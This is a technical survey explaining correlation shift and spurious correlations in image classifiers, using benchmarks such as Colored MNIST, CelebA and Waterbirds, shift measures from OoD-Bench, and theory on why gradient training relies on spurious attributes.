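# Learned representations under correlation shift: why models that exploit dataset correlations fail on new domains, and what has been tried

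## Classifiers, representations and the correlated datasets used to test them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. Any feature of the pictures that correlates with the label helps to produce a match, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with a thought experiment in which most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A classifier can do well on these pictures by recognising the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a real case,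 in which neural networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

A correlation shift exposes such a classifier, because some attribute correlates with the label differently in the training data than in the data the classifier is used on. Much of the research on this problem examines the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, to find what properties they would need for the answer to stay correct under the shift.

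### The parts of a classifier

Researchers find it convenient to divide the layers of a neural network into two parts. The encoder, which is every layer except the last, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = \Phi(x)$, called the representation. The final layer turns the representation into a prediction. In ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs that many of the experiments use, the representation has 2,048 entries. To get the representation from a trained network, one removes the final layer and reads off the numbers that would have gone into it, as Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) do in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

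The final layer is usually linear. For each class $k$, it uses a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ to compute the score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$ from the representation $z$, and it predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, the boundary between them is flat and consists of the points where $(w_1 - w_0)\cdot z + (b_1 - b_0) = 0$. The final layer can therefore only weight the entries of the representation and add them up. If the encoder records the shape of a bird in some entries and the background in others, a different set of weights gives a classifier that ignores the background, but no choice of weights can recover the shape if the encoder has discarded it.

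Ordinary training adjusts both parts together. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Every example has the same weight in the average.

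The case for this procedure assumes that the examples in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they do, and there is enough data, the average training loss is a good estimate of the loss to expect later. Researchers often arrange their data to make this assumption true. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test fair by the usual standard, but it also destroys the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

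### Attributes, groups and environments

An attribute is a property of an example that somebody could label, such as the colour of a digit, the background behind a bird, or whether a face is smiling. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) treats attributes as the underlying factors that generate an image, and allows them to be correlated, as keyboards and monitors are in photographs of desks. The label is the attribute that the classifier has to predict.

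A spurious attribute correlates with the label in training, but nobody expects the correlation to hold when the model is used. A core feature keeps its relation to the label. Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. A background such as a lake is spurious when the task is to classify birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues also ran their bird experiments with the background as the label, and there the bird was the spurious attribute.

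In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute value, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups. For the cows and camels, these are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The groups that follow the correlation are large, and those that break it are small.

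An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a year. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in green pasture, and 90% in another's. Both environments can contain all four groups, but in different proportions. The difference between groups and environments matters because some methods need to know which environment each training example came from, others need to know its group, and a dataset may supply only one of the two.

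### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST so that they would know exactly how good each possible rule is. They started from the ordinary grey digits and made the dataset in four steps.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the classifier has to predict.
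3. Draw a colour code by copying the final label and flipping the copy with probability $p_e$, which depends on the environment. It is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes the original network, whose input image has one 14 × 14 grid for each of two colours, or 392 numbers in total. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), each training environment has 30,000 images and the test environment has 10,000.

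The rule "red means 1, green means 0" is wrong exactly when step 3 flipped the code, so it scores 80% and 90% in the two training environments and 10% at test. A classifier that reads digits perfectly but ignores colour is wrong exactly when step 2 flipped the label, so it scores 75% in all three. The colour rule is therefore more accurate by 5 and 15 points in the training environments, but less accurate by 65 points at test.

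The flipped labels in step 2 make colour a better guide to the label than shape in the training environments, even for a network that can recognise both. Without the flips, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a network that had learned to recognise digits would gain nothing from colour. In the training environment with 10% colour flips, only shape is right on 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% of images, while only colour is right on 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5%. In the other training environment, the figures are 15% and 20%. The most accurate rule for either environment therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree. In the test environment, only shape is right on 67.5% of images and only colour on 2.5%.

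Ordinary training produces a network that behaves much like the colour rule. The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% at test, where guessing would score 50%. The same kind of network trained on grey digits scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test, close to the 75% ceiling, so it could learn the shapes.

### The CelebA hair-colour task

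Unlike Colored MNIST, which is entirely artificial, CelebA consists of real photographs in which the correlation was already present. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) assembled it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, and a professional labelling company marked forty attributes on every image. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). Liu and colleagues split the dataset by person, so nobody in the training set appears in the test set.

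Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a test of spurious correlation. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which CelebA records as male or not male. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the size of every group:

| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
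| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Unlike colour in Colored MNIST, gender here is a poor guide to the label, hair colour, on its own. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, because about 76% of the women are not blond. Gender helps when combined with the hair's appearance. Only about 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so when the hair is hard to judge, a male face is a strong reason to answer "not blond".

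A classifier that is wrong about every blond man and right about everybody else would make 1,387 mistakes on 162,770 training images, an error of 0.85%, and 180 mistakes on 19,962 test images, an error of 0.90%. Its accuracy would be above 99% on both sets, which is excellent by the usual measure, despite its complete failure on blond men.

Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy next to the average. They compute the accuracy separately in each group and take the lowest. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, write it as a minimum over groups $g$, which in simpler notation is

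$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; \text{acc}_g, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \, \text{acc}_g$$

where $\text{acc}_g$ is the accuracy within group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is that group's share of the data. The imaginary classifier scores 99% on the second measure and 0% on the first.

The two formulas also explain why worst-group accuracy is useful when correlations shift. If the groups change in size but the kind of images within each group stays the same, only the shares $\alpha_g$ change. Average accuracy can then change, but it cannot fall below the worst group's accuracy, because a weighted average is never lower than its lowest term. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule is right on every image whose colour matches its label and wrong on every other image. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 0% in all three environments, so measuring it on the training data would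 have revealed the problem even though average accuracy there was high. The shape rule scores about 75% in every group.

Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the hair-colour task in the ordinary way, and it reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Luo and colleagues repeated this in 2026 and got 95.5% and 44.6%. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each one changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and differences of a point or two between methods deserve little weight.

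### Waterbirds

The third dataset combines real photographs with an artificial correlation. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. The set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be 95% accurate on the training set.

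The same rule would score 50% on the test set, because Sagawa and colleagues put half the birds of each type on each background there to have enough examples of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. A plain average over the test images would therefore reflect a different mix of birds and backgrounds from the one in training, so they weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. With ordinary training, the weighted average was 97.3% and accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%.

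Results on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST are not always comparable between papers, because experimenters divide the data differently. Kim and colleagues train on three of the four groups and test on the remaining small one, where ordinary training scores 48.4% on Waterbirds, 35.5% on CelebA and 0.9% on Colored MNIST. Medina and colleagues divide Waterbirds into environments with different group proportions and report a worst-group accuracy of 23.7% for ordinary training, with a spread of 21 points between runs. Luo and colleagues keep the standard division and report 73.2%.

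## What correlation shift is and how it is measured

Data can change between training and use in several ways, and the fall of the colour rule in Colored MNIST from 90% accuracy to 10% comes from only one of them. Let $p$ stand for probabilities in the training data and $q$ for probabilities in the data the classifier is used on. A correlation shift between the label $y$ and an attribute $a$ meets three conditions:

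$$p(a)\,q(a) > 0 \text{ for every } a, \qquad p(y) = q(y), \qquad p(y \mid a) \neq q(y \mid a) \text{ for some } a, y$$

Under correlation shift, every value of the attribute occurs in both environments and the labels are equally common in both, but the attribute predicts the label differently in each. Waterbirds meets these conditions once the two types of bird are given equal weight, because the background matches the bird far more often in training than at test. Funke and colleagues use the term more broadly for any change in how two attributes are correlated, whether or not one of them is the label.

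### Neighbouring kinds of shift

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of image is, $p(x)$ | The label's probabilities given the image, $p(y \mid x)$ | A bird classifier learns from daytime photographs with a few from dusk, and then gets mostly dusk |
| Label shift | How common each label is, $p(y)$ | The images that go with each label, $p(x \mid y)$ | 10% of the chest X-rays in training show pneumonia, against 40% in an emergency ward |
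| Diversity shift | Some features occur in only one environment | The features that determine the label | Training has photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the test has sketches |
| Subpopulation shift | The sizes of the groups | The images within each group | Women are 58% of the faces in training and 30% in use, with the same share of blonds within each gender |
| Correlation shift | How the attribute predicts the label, $p(y \mid a)$ | The attribute's possible values, and $p(y)$ | Red digits mostly have label 1 in training and label 0 at test |

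These categories overlap. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label regardless of the background, so $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both environments when $x$ is the whole image. The dataset therefore has a covariate shift in the image and a correlation shift in the background. Colored MNIST is different because its labels are noisy. A red digit between 5 and 9 has label 1 with probability 96% in the training environment with 10% colour flips, but only 25% at test, so even a classifier that uses the whole image needs a different rule at test. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ is usually called concept shift. *NICO++* (2023) presents a collection of photographs for testing classifiers on new domains, along with measures of covariate shift and concept shift, and counts high covariate shift and low concept shift as merits.

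Researchers also use the names inconsistently. *ODP-Bench* (2025) classifies Waterbirds and CelebA under subpopulation shift and uses only the worst group as test data. A CelebA test set of only blond men contains no women, which by the definitions above is also a diversity shift and a label shift. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, use "subpopulation shift" for a change in $p(y)$, which is label shift in the table. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, treat diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and attribute correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both the label and some of the features.

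### Two formulas

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on diversity shift and correlation shift, so that they could compare training methods on datasets of each kind. They start by separating the features that determine an image's label from those that do not. An airplane is an airplane whatever its colour, and whether it is parked or flying. They assume that the features that determine the label occur in both environments and predict it equally well in both. The remaining features go into two sets. $\mathcal{S}$ contains every feature value $z$ that occurs in only one environment, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains every $z$ that occurs in both. The two measures are

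$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

and both lie between 0 and 1. If style were the only feature, and the test consisted of sketches while the training data had none, every style would belong to $\mathcal{S}$ and $D_{\text{div}}$ would be ½(1 + 1) = 1.

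In the second formula, the sum over labels measures how much the predictions from $z$ differ between the two environments, and the square root gives little weight to values of $z$ that are rare in either one. For example, a value found in 1% of the training images and 49% of the test images gets a weight of √(0.01 × 0.49) = 0.07, whereas a plain average of the two shares would be 0.25. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would also be reasonable. Their formula, like the definition at the start of this section, requires $p(y) = q(y)$, because a change in label frequencies would alter $p(y \mid z)$ even for a feature such as shape. They reweight the examples when a dataset doesn't meet this condition.

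Colored MNIST is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that colour and label agree on 10% of the images in a single training environment and on 90% at test, and let $z$ be the colour. Half the images are red and half are green in both environments, so each colour has a weight of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,0.5\,\big(|0.1-0.9| + |0.9-0.1|\big) + 0.5\,\big(|0.9-0.1| + |0.1-0.9|\big)\Big] = 0.8$$

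When both colours and both labels are equally common, as here, the correlation shift is the difference between the two rates of agreement. If the test rate is also 10%, it is 0. Diversity shift is 0 throughout, because both colours occur in both environments.

### Estimating the shifts from images

Nobody has a list of the features in $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ for ordinary photographs, so Ye and colleagues get the features from a neural network in four steps.

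1. They draw equal numbers of images from the two environments, with every label equally frequent, and train a network to tell which environment each image came from. An encoder reduces the image to eight numbers, and a classifier receives those numbers together with the image's label.
2. They keep the encoder and fit a smooth density to its outputs in each environment, and another for each label within each environment. The technique, kernel density estimation, puts a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up.
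3. They draw 10,000 random points from a density fitted to both environments together. A point where either environment's density is practically zero counts towards diversity shift, and a point where both are clearly above zero counts towards correlation shift.
4. They use Bayes' rule to turn the densities for each label into $p(y \mid z)$ and $q(y \mid z)$, and average over the points to approximate the integrals.

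The network can find a correlation shift because step 1 includes the label. Guessing the environment of a Colored MNIST image from colour alone is right at most half the time. Adding the label raises this to 90% if colour and label agree in 10% of images in one environment and 90% in the other.

To check the method, Ye and colleagues held the training rate at 10% and varied the test rate. The table lists their estimates next to the values calculated by hand from the formula.

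| Agreement at test | Formula, colour alone | Formula, colour and shape together | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The estimates follow the values for colour alone, but are 10% to 20% lower wherever there is a shift, possibly because the encoder's eight numbers also depend on the digit's shape. If they do, and if the labels have the original dataset's 25% noise, the formula applies to four combinations of shape and colour and gives values close to the estimates. The smoothing in step 2 could also lower the estimates, so this match does not prove that shape is the reason.

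Ye and colleagues also applied two general measures of the distance between distributions to the same images. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the data, and earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. Correlation shift barely changed either measure. MMD was 0.00 with no correlation shift and 0.01 at the largest, and EMD was 0.06 and 0.08. The images alone differ little between environments, since the digits come from the same collection and half of them are red in both. The shift changes which labels the red digits have. In the images, this appears only in how often digits from 5 to 9 are red, which is 30% of the time in training and 70% at test, a small difference compared with the ordinary variation in handwriting. When Ye and colleagues turned the test digits blue, MMD rose to 1.00, and their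 own method gave a diversity shift of 0.93 and a correlation shift of 0.00.

On real photographs the estimates are less dependable. A revised version, *OoDBench+* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), has a new formula for correlation shift and sets the thresholds of step 3 separately for each dataset. The two shifts now add up to a standard quantity, the squared Hellinger distance between the joint distributions of label and feature, which makes the correlation part

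$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sum_{y} \Big(\sqrt{p(y,z)} - \sqrt{q(y,z)}\Big)^2 dz$$

For colour agreement of 10% and 90%, the new formula gives 0.40 instead of 0.80, so old and new values are not on the same scale. Its advantage is that adding shape to colour leaves the Colored MNIST result unchanged.

| Dataset | Diversity shift, 2021 | Correlation shift, 2021 | Diversity shift, 2025 | Correlation shift, 2025 |
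| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in different places) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| CelebA (hair colour and gender) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in different surroundings) | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 (compared with ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

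The division into two kinds of dataset survived the revision, except for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of pictures for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The two sets look alike to people, but classifiers do worse on the newer one, and in 2021 Ye and colleagues thought correlation shift might be part of the reason. Their estimate of its correlation shift, 0.49, was second only to the one for Colored MNIST. Keeping the old formula but setting the thresholds separately cut the estimate to 0.24. For the revision they also merged ImageNet-V2's 1,000 classes into 400, because ten images per class were too few for a good density estimate. ImageNet-V2 now ranks below PACS, a dataset dominated by diversity shift, so the 2021 figure is weak evidence for their explanation.

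The estimate also depends on the network used. With one larger network, trained for 4,000 epochs, the 2021 method gave between 0.82 and 0.98 for Colored MNIST, more than the 0.80 that the formula gives for colour at rates of 10% and 90%. The estimates are precise enough to identify which kind of shift dominates a dataset, but not to rank datasets with similar values.

### What makes an attribute spurious

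Both measures leave out the features that determine the label, so someone has to decide which features those are. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation does not carry over to new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). Only 4% of the papers relied on causation. A paper could give more than one reason.

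The most common reason is that the attribute's statistical relation to the label varies. In the notation of Barsbey and colleagues, $p(x^c \mid y)$ for the core features $x^c$ is the same in training and test, while $p(x^s \mid y)$ for the spurious features $x^s$ differs. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious correlations by their effect, as relationships that raise accuracy on data like the training data and lower it elsewhere.

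Statisticians traditionally use a different, causal definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines two variables as spuriously correlated when their association is due to coincidence or an outside variable. The two definitions would pick out the same attributes if causal relations were always stable and non-causal ones never were. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) comes close to assuming this. It holds the causal relations fixed across domains and lets only the non-causal dependence between label and attribute vary, either because an outside cause has a different distribution or because the data selection differs.

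Colour in Colored MNIST does not fit that assumption. The colour is a noisy copy of the label, so changing the label changes the colour, which meets a common test of causation that Bell and Wang describe. The label therefore causes the colour, and the field's best-known spurious attribute is not spurious in the traditional sense. A stricter definition, which requires the attribute to cause the label, would not count colour as causal, but it would still count other unstable relations as causal. For example, long droughts cause poor harvests, so a model that predicted harvests from dry soil in satellite pictures would be using a real cause, but it would still go wrong in a region where farmers irrigate from deep wells.

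Bell and Wang's example of moonlight and tides illustrates the opposite case, a relation that is stable but not causal. The phase of the moon affects both how bright the night is and how far the tide moves. Changing the brightness would not change the tide, so the correlation is spurious under the causal definition. But because the relation is stable, a model that predicted tides from brightness might continue to do reasonably well, and the statistical definition would not count the correlation as spurious.

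Chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes have the same causal structure. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more laureates per person, and Funke and colleagues note that national wealth explains most of the association. But this correlation is much less reliable than the moonlight one. It would largely disappear among equally rich countries, and a fall in the price of cocoa could change it everywhere. The statistical definition is more useful for prediction because the causal definition classifies moonlight and chocolate the same way, although only moonlight is safe to predict from. The causal definition is the right one for choosing interventions, such as whether a government should subsidise chocolate to get more laureates.

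Neither definition covers correlations that are real and stable but that people object to using. Bell and Wang's clearest case is software that detects abusive comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so a mention of such a group does predict abuse, but a model that learns this will flag harmless comments in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. The normative objection is that the model should not use the correlation, however well it holds. The same reasoning is partly why researchers call gender spurious in the CelebA hair-colour task, although Bell and Wang doubt that a mistake about hair colour does much harm.

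In a milder version of the normative answer, whether a correlation is spurious depends only on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those that a particular dataset creates. Waterbirds do live near water, so a birdwatcher would sensibly use the surroundings as a clue. That correlation is spurious only because of the choice of task. If one photographer had taken most of the waterbird pictures and signed them, the correlation between signature and label would exist only in the dataset.

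The statistical answer also depends on a choice of which environments count. Every correlation fails in some imaginable environment, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify the ones they have in mind. In the Colored MNIST experiment, when colour agrees with the label 10% of the time in both training and test, colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy. This is better than shape does, so a classifier would be right to rely on colour. If colour instead agreed with the label 90% of the time at test, the same classifier would be wrong 90% of the time.

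## Why a trained model relies on a correlation

In Colored MNIST, the noisy labels make colour the best predictor during training. The same reasoning applies to any dataset in which the core feature does not fully determine the label. It does not obviously apply to Waterbirds, where a classifier that used only the bird could be right every time, but ordinary training produces a network that often fails when the background does not match the bird. To explain such a case, we need to know which of several perfectly accurate solutions training reaches.

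### Noisy inputs make the correlation useful

Funke and colleagues give a minimal example of a correlation that helps a model. Two attributes, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The model has to estimate both from a noisy measurement of each, $x = s + n$. The attributes could be the temperatures in two neighbouring towns, each measured with an imprecise thermometer. A high reading in the second town is then evidence that the first town is warm too.

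If $C_s$ and $C_n$ are the covariance matrices of the attributes and the noise, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

$$\hat{s} = C_s\,(C_s + C_n)^{-1}\,x$$

With a noise variance of 0.1, one can find this matrix by hand from the sum and the difference of the two measurements.

1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has a signal variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 and a noise variance of 0.2. The best estimate of $s_1 + s_2$ is therefore 3.6/3.8 = 0.947 times the measured sum.
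2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ has a signal variance of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 and the same noise. The best estimate of $s_1 - s_2$ is only 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 times the measured difference.
3. Since $s_1$ is half of the sum plus the difference, $\hat{s}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}[0.947(x_1 + x_2) + 0.667(x_1 - x_2)] = 0.81x_1 + 0.14x_2$.

By symmetry the whole matrix is

$$C_s\,(C_s + C_n)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.14 \\ 0.14 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

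The weight of 0.14 on the other town's thermometer is the model's reliance on the correlation. Large differences between the towns are rare in the training data, so part of a measured difference is probably noise, and the estimate pulls the two values together. This explains 91.9% of the variance of the attributes in training. The same matrix explains 87.6% if the correlation falls to 0, and 83.3% if it falls to −0.8. The best estimate from a town's own thermometer alone, $x_1/1.1$, explains 90.9% at any correlation. Using the other thermometer therefore adds one percentage point in training but loses more than seven when the correlation reverses.

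Funke and colleagues print the noise variance as 0.01, but 0.1 is the value that reproduces their matrix and percentages. The difference matters, because the harm depends heavily on the noise. The same calculation for other noise levels gives:

| Noise variance | Training, correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 | Own measurement only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
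| 0.1 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 36.8% | 14.2% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 13.9% | 4.2% | −5.5% | 9.1% |

When there is very little noise, the model does not need the second measurement. When there is a lot, its estimates stay close to the average and it has less accuracy to lose, although at −5.5% it does worse than always guessing the average. The drop in accuracy from training to zero correlation is largest at intermediate noise levels, as Funke and colleagues also found when they varied the noise and the correlation.

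More data from the same source or a better optimiser would not help here, because the matrix is already the exact solution. To get a different solution, Funke and colleagues have to add a requirement to the squared error, such as independence between the two estimates once one of the attributes is known. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression with many inputs, where a model's reliance on the spurious feature trades off against its loss on data like the training data.

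Noise seems to matter in images too. When Funke and colleagues moved on to pairs of handwritten digits, they covered parts of the digits because ordinary training already did well on clean ones. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, added noise to Waterbirds and compared an ordinary model with one that gives every group equal weight, measuring how much better the second explains the worst group. Noise on the birds widened this gap, while noise on the backgrounds narrowed it. So even on Waterbirds, part of the reliance on the background may come from birds that are hard to make out. The same may be true of hair colour in CelebA, which many theorists treat as perfectly visible.

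### When the core feature is enough

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether noise and difficulty are the whole story. They wrote down premises under which a linear classifier ought to have no reason to use the spurious attribute:

1. The core features determine the label in every environment.
2. The core features have the same distribution in every environment.
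3. Among examples with the same label, the core features and the spurious attribute are independent.
4. The spurious attribute has only two values in training.
5. The core features and the spurious attribute occupy separate coordinates of the input, so the model does not have to untangle them.

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of a linear classifier's weights even after it classifies every training example correctly. The examples closest to the boundary then contribute nearly all of the remaining loss, and the boundary slowly turns until its distance from the closest examples is as large as possible. The result is the max-margin classifier, which can also be defined as the one with the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

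In the simplest dataset that satisfies the premises, the core feature and the attribute are each 1 or −1. An example with label 1 is at (1, 1) if it follows the correlation and at (1, −1) if it breaks it. Examples with label −1 have both signs flipped. The weights must satisfy $w_c + w_s \geq 1$ and $w_c - w_s \geq 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $w_c \geq 1$, so the shortest solution is $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. The classifier ignores the attribute even if 99.9% of the examples follow the correlation, because the solution depends on the positions of the points, not on how many examples are at each position.

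Yet Nagarajan and colleagues saw the failure on data that meet all five premises. They trained a max-margin classifier on handwritten digits, represented so that a linear boundary could separate the classes perfectly, with one extra coordinate for colour. The stronger the correlation between colour and label in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed it. The four-point dataset must therefore contain a further premise that real data violate. In that dataset, the core feature separates the classes as widely among the majority of examples, which follow the correlation, as among the minority, which break it.

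In real data, the minority group is usually easier to separate because it is small. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more digit images they trained on, the larger the norm of the weights needed to separate them. They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because a larger sample contains more of the rare, hard examples. They call the resulting gap in norm between the majority and the minority a geometric skew.

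For instance, suppose that one image in a hundred is hard, with a core value of 1 instead of 4, and that the attribute is 2 or −2. About ten of 950 majority images will be hard, but there is a 61% chance that none of 50 minority images will be. If none are, the shortest weights are $w_c = 0.4$ and $w_s = 0.3$, with a length of 0.5. A classifier that used only the core feature would need $w_c = 1$, which is twice as long.

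| Example with label 1 | Core value | Attribute value | Score from the core feature only | Score from the max-margin classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard, follows the correlation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Easy, breaks the correlation | 4 | −2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Hard, breaks the correlation (not in training) | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 |

The attribute moves the hard majority images over the threshold, and the minority images have enough margin to remain correctly classified despite it. Both classifiers label all the training data correctly, but the max-margin one mislabels the third kind of image.

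Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the length of the weights needed to separate the minority by its core features, divided by the length needed for the whole training set. If the attribute is 1 or −1, its weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_s \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When the minority is as hard to separate as the full set, $r = 1$ and the weight cannot be positive. As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the weight must be close to 1 or larger, enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The lower bound is informative only when $r$ is below ¼.

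### Training stops before the correlation fades

Even without a geometric skew, the classifier would need infinite training to reach its max-margin solution. With the same four points, and 95% of the examples following the correlation, training starts with equal loss on every example. The first step therefore moves the weights towards the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. That average is 1 for the core feature and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the attribute, so after one small step the attribute has 90% as much weight as the core feature.

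Later steps correct this, but very slowly. For the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, one can solve the equations exactly. If a share $p$ of the examples follows the correlation, then after training time $t$ (the number of steps times their size)

$$\frac{w_s}{w_c} = \frac{\ln(1 + 2pt) - \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)}{\ln(1 + 2pt) + \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)}$$

For $p = 0.95$ the ratio is 0.37 at $t = 100$, 0.18 at $t = 10{,}000$ and still 0.11 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. As the classifier improves, the losses shrink, and so do the corrections. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They prove that for all tasks of this kind the ratio falls only as fast as $1/\ln t$, and that it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

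To isolate the effect in neural networks, they needed data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They made two copies of every image, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature disagreed. Then they duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin solution for a linear model stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals.

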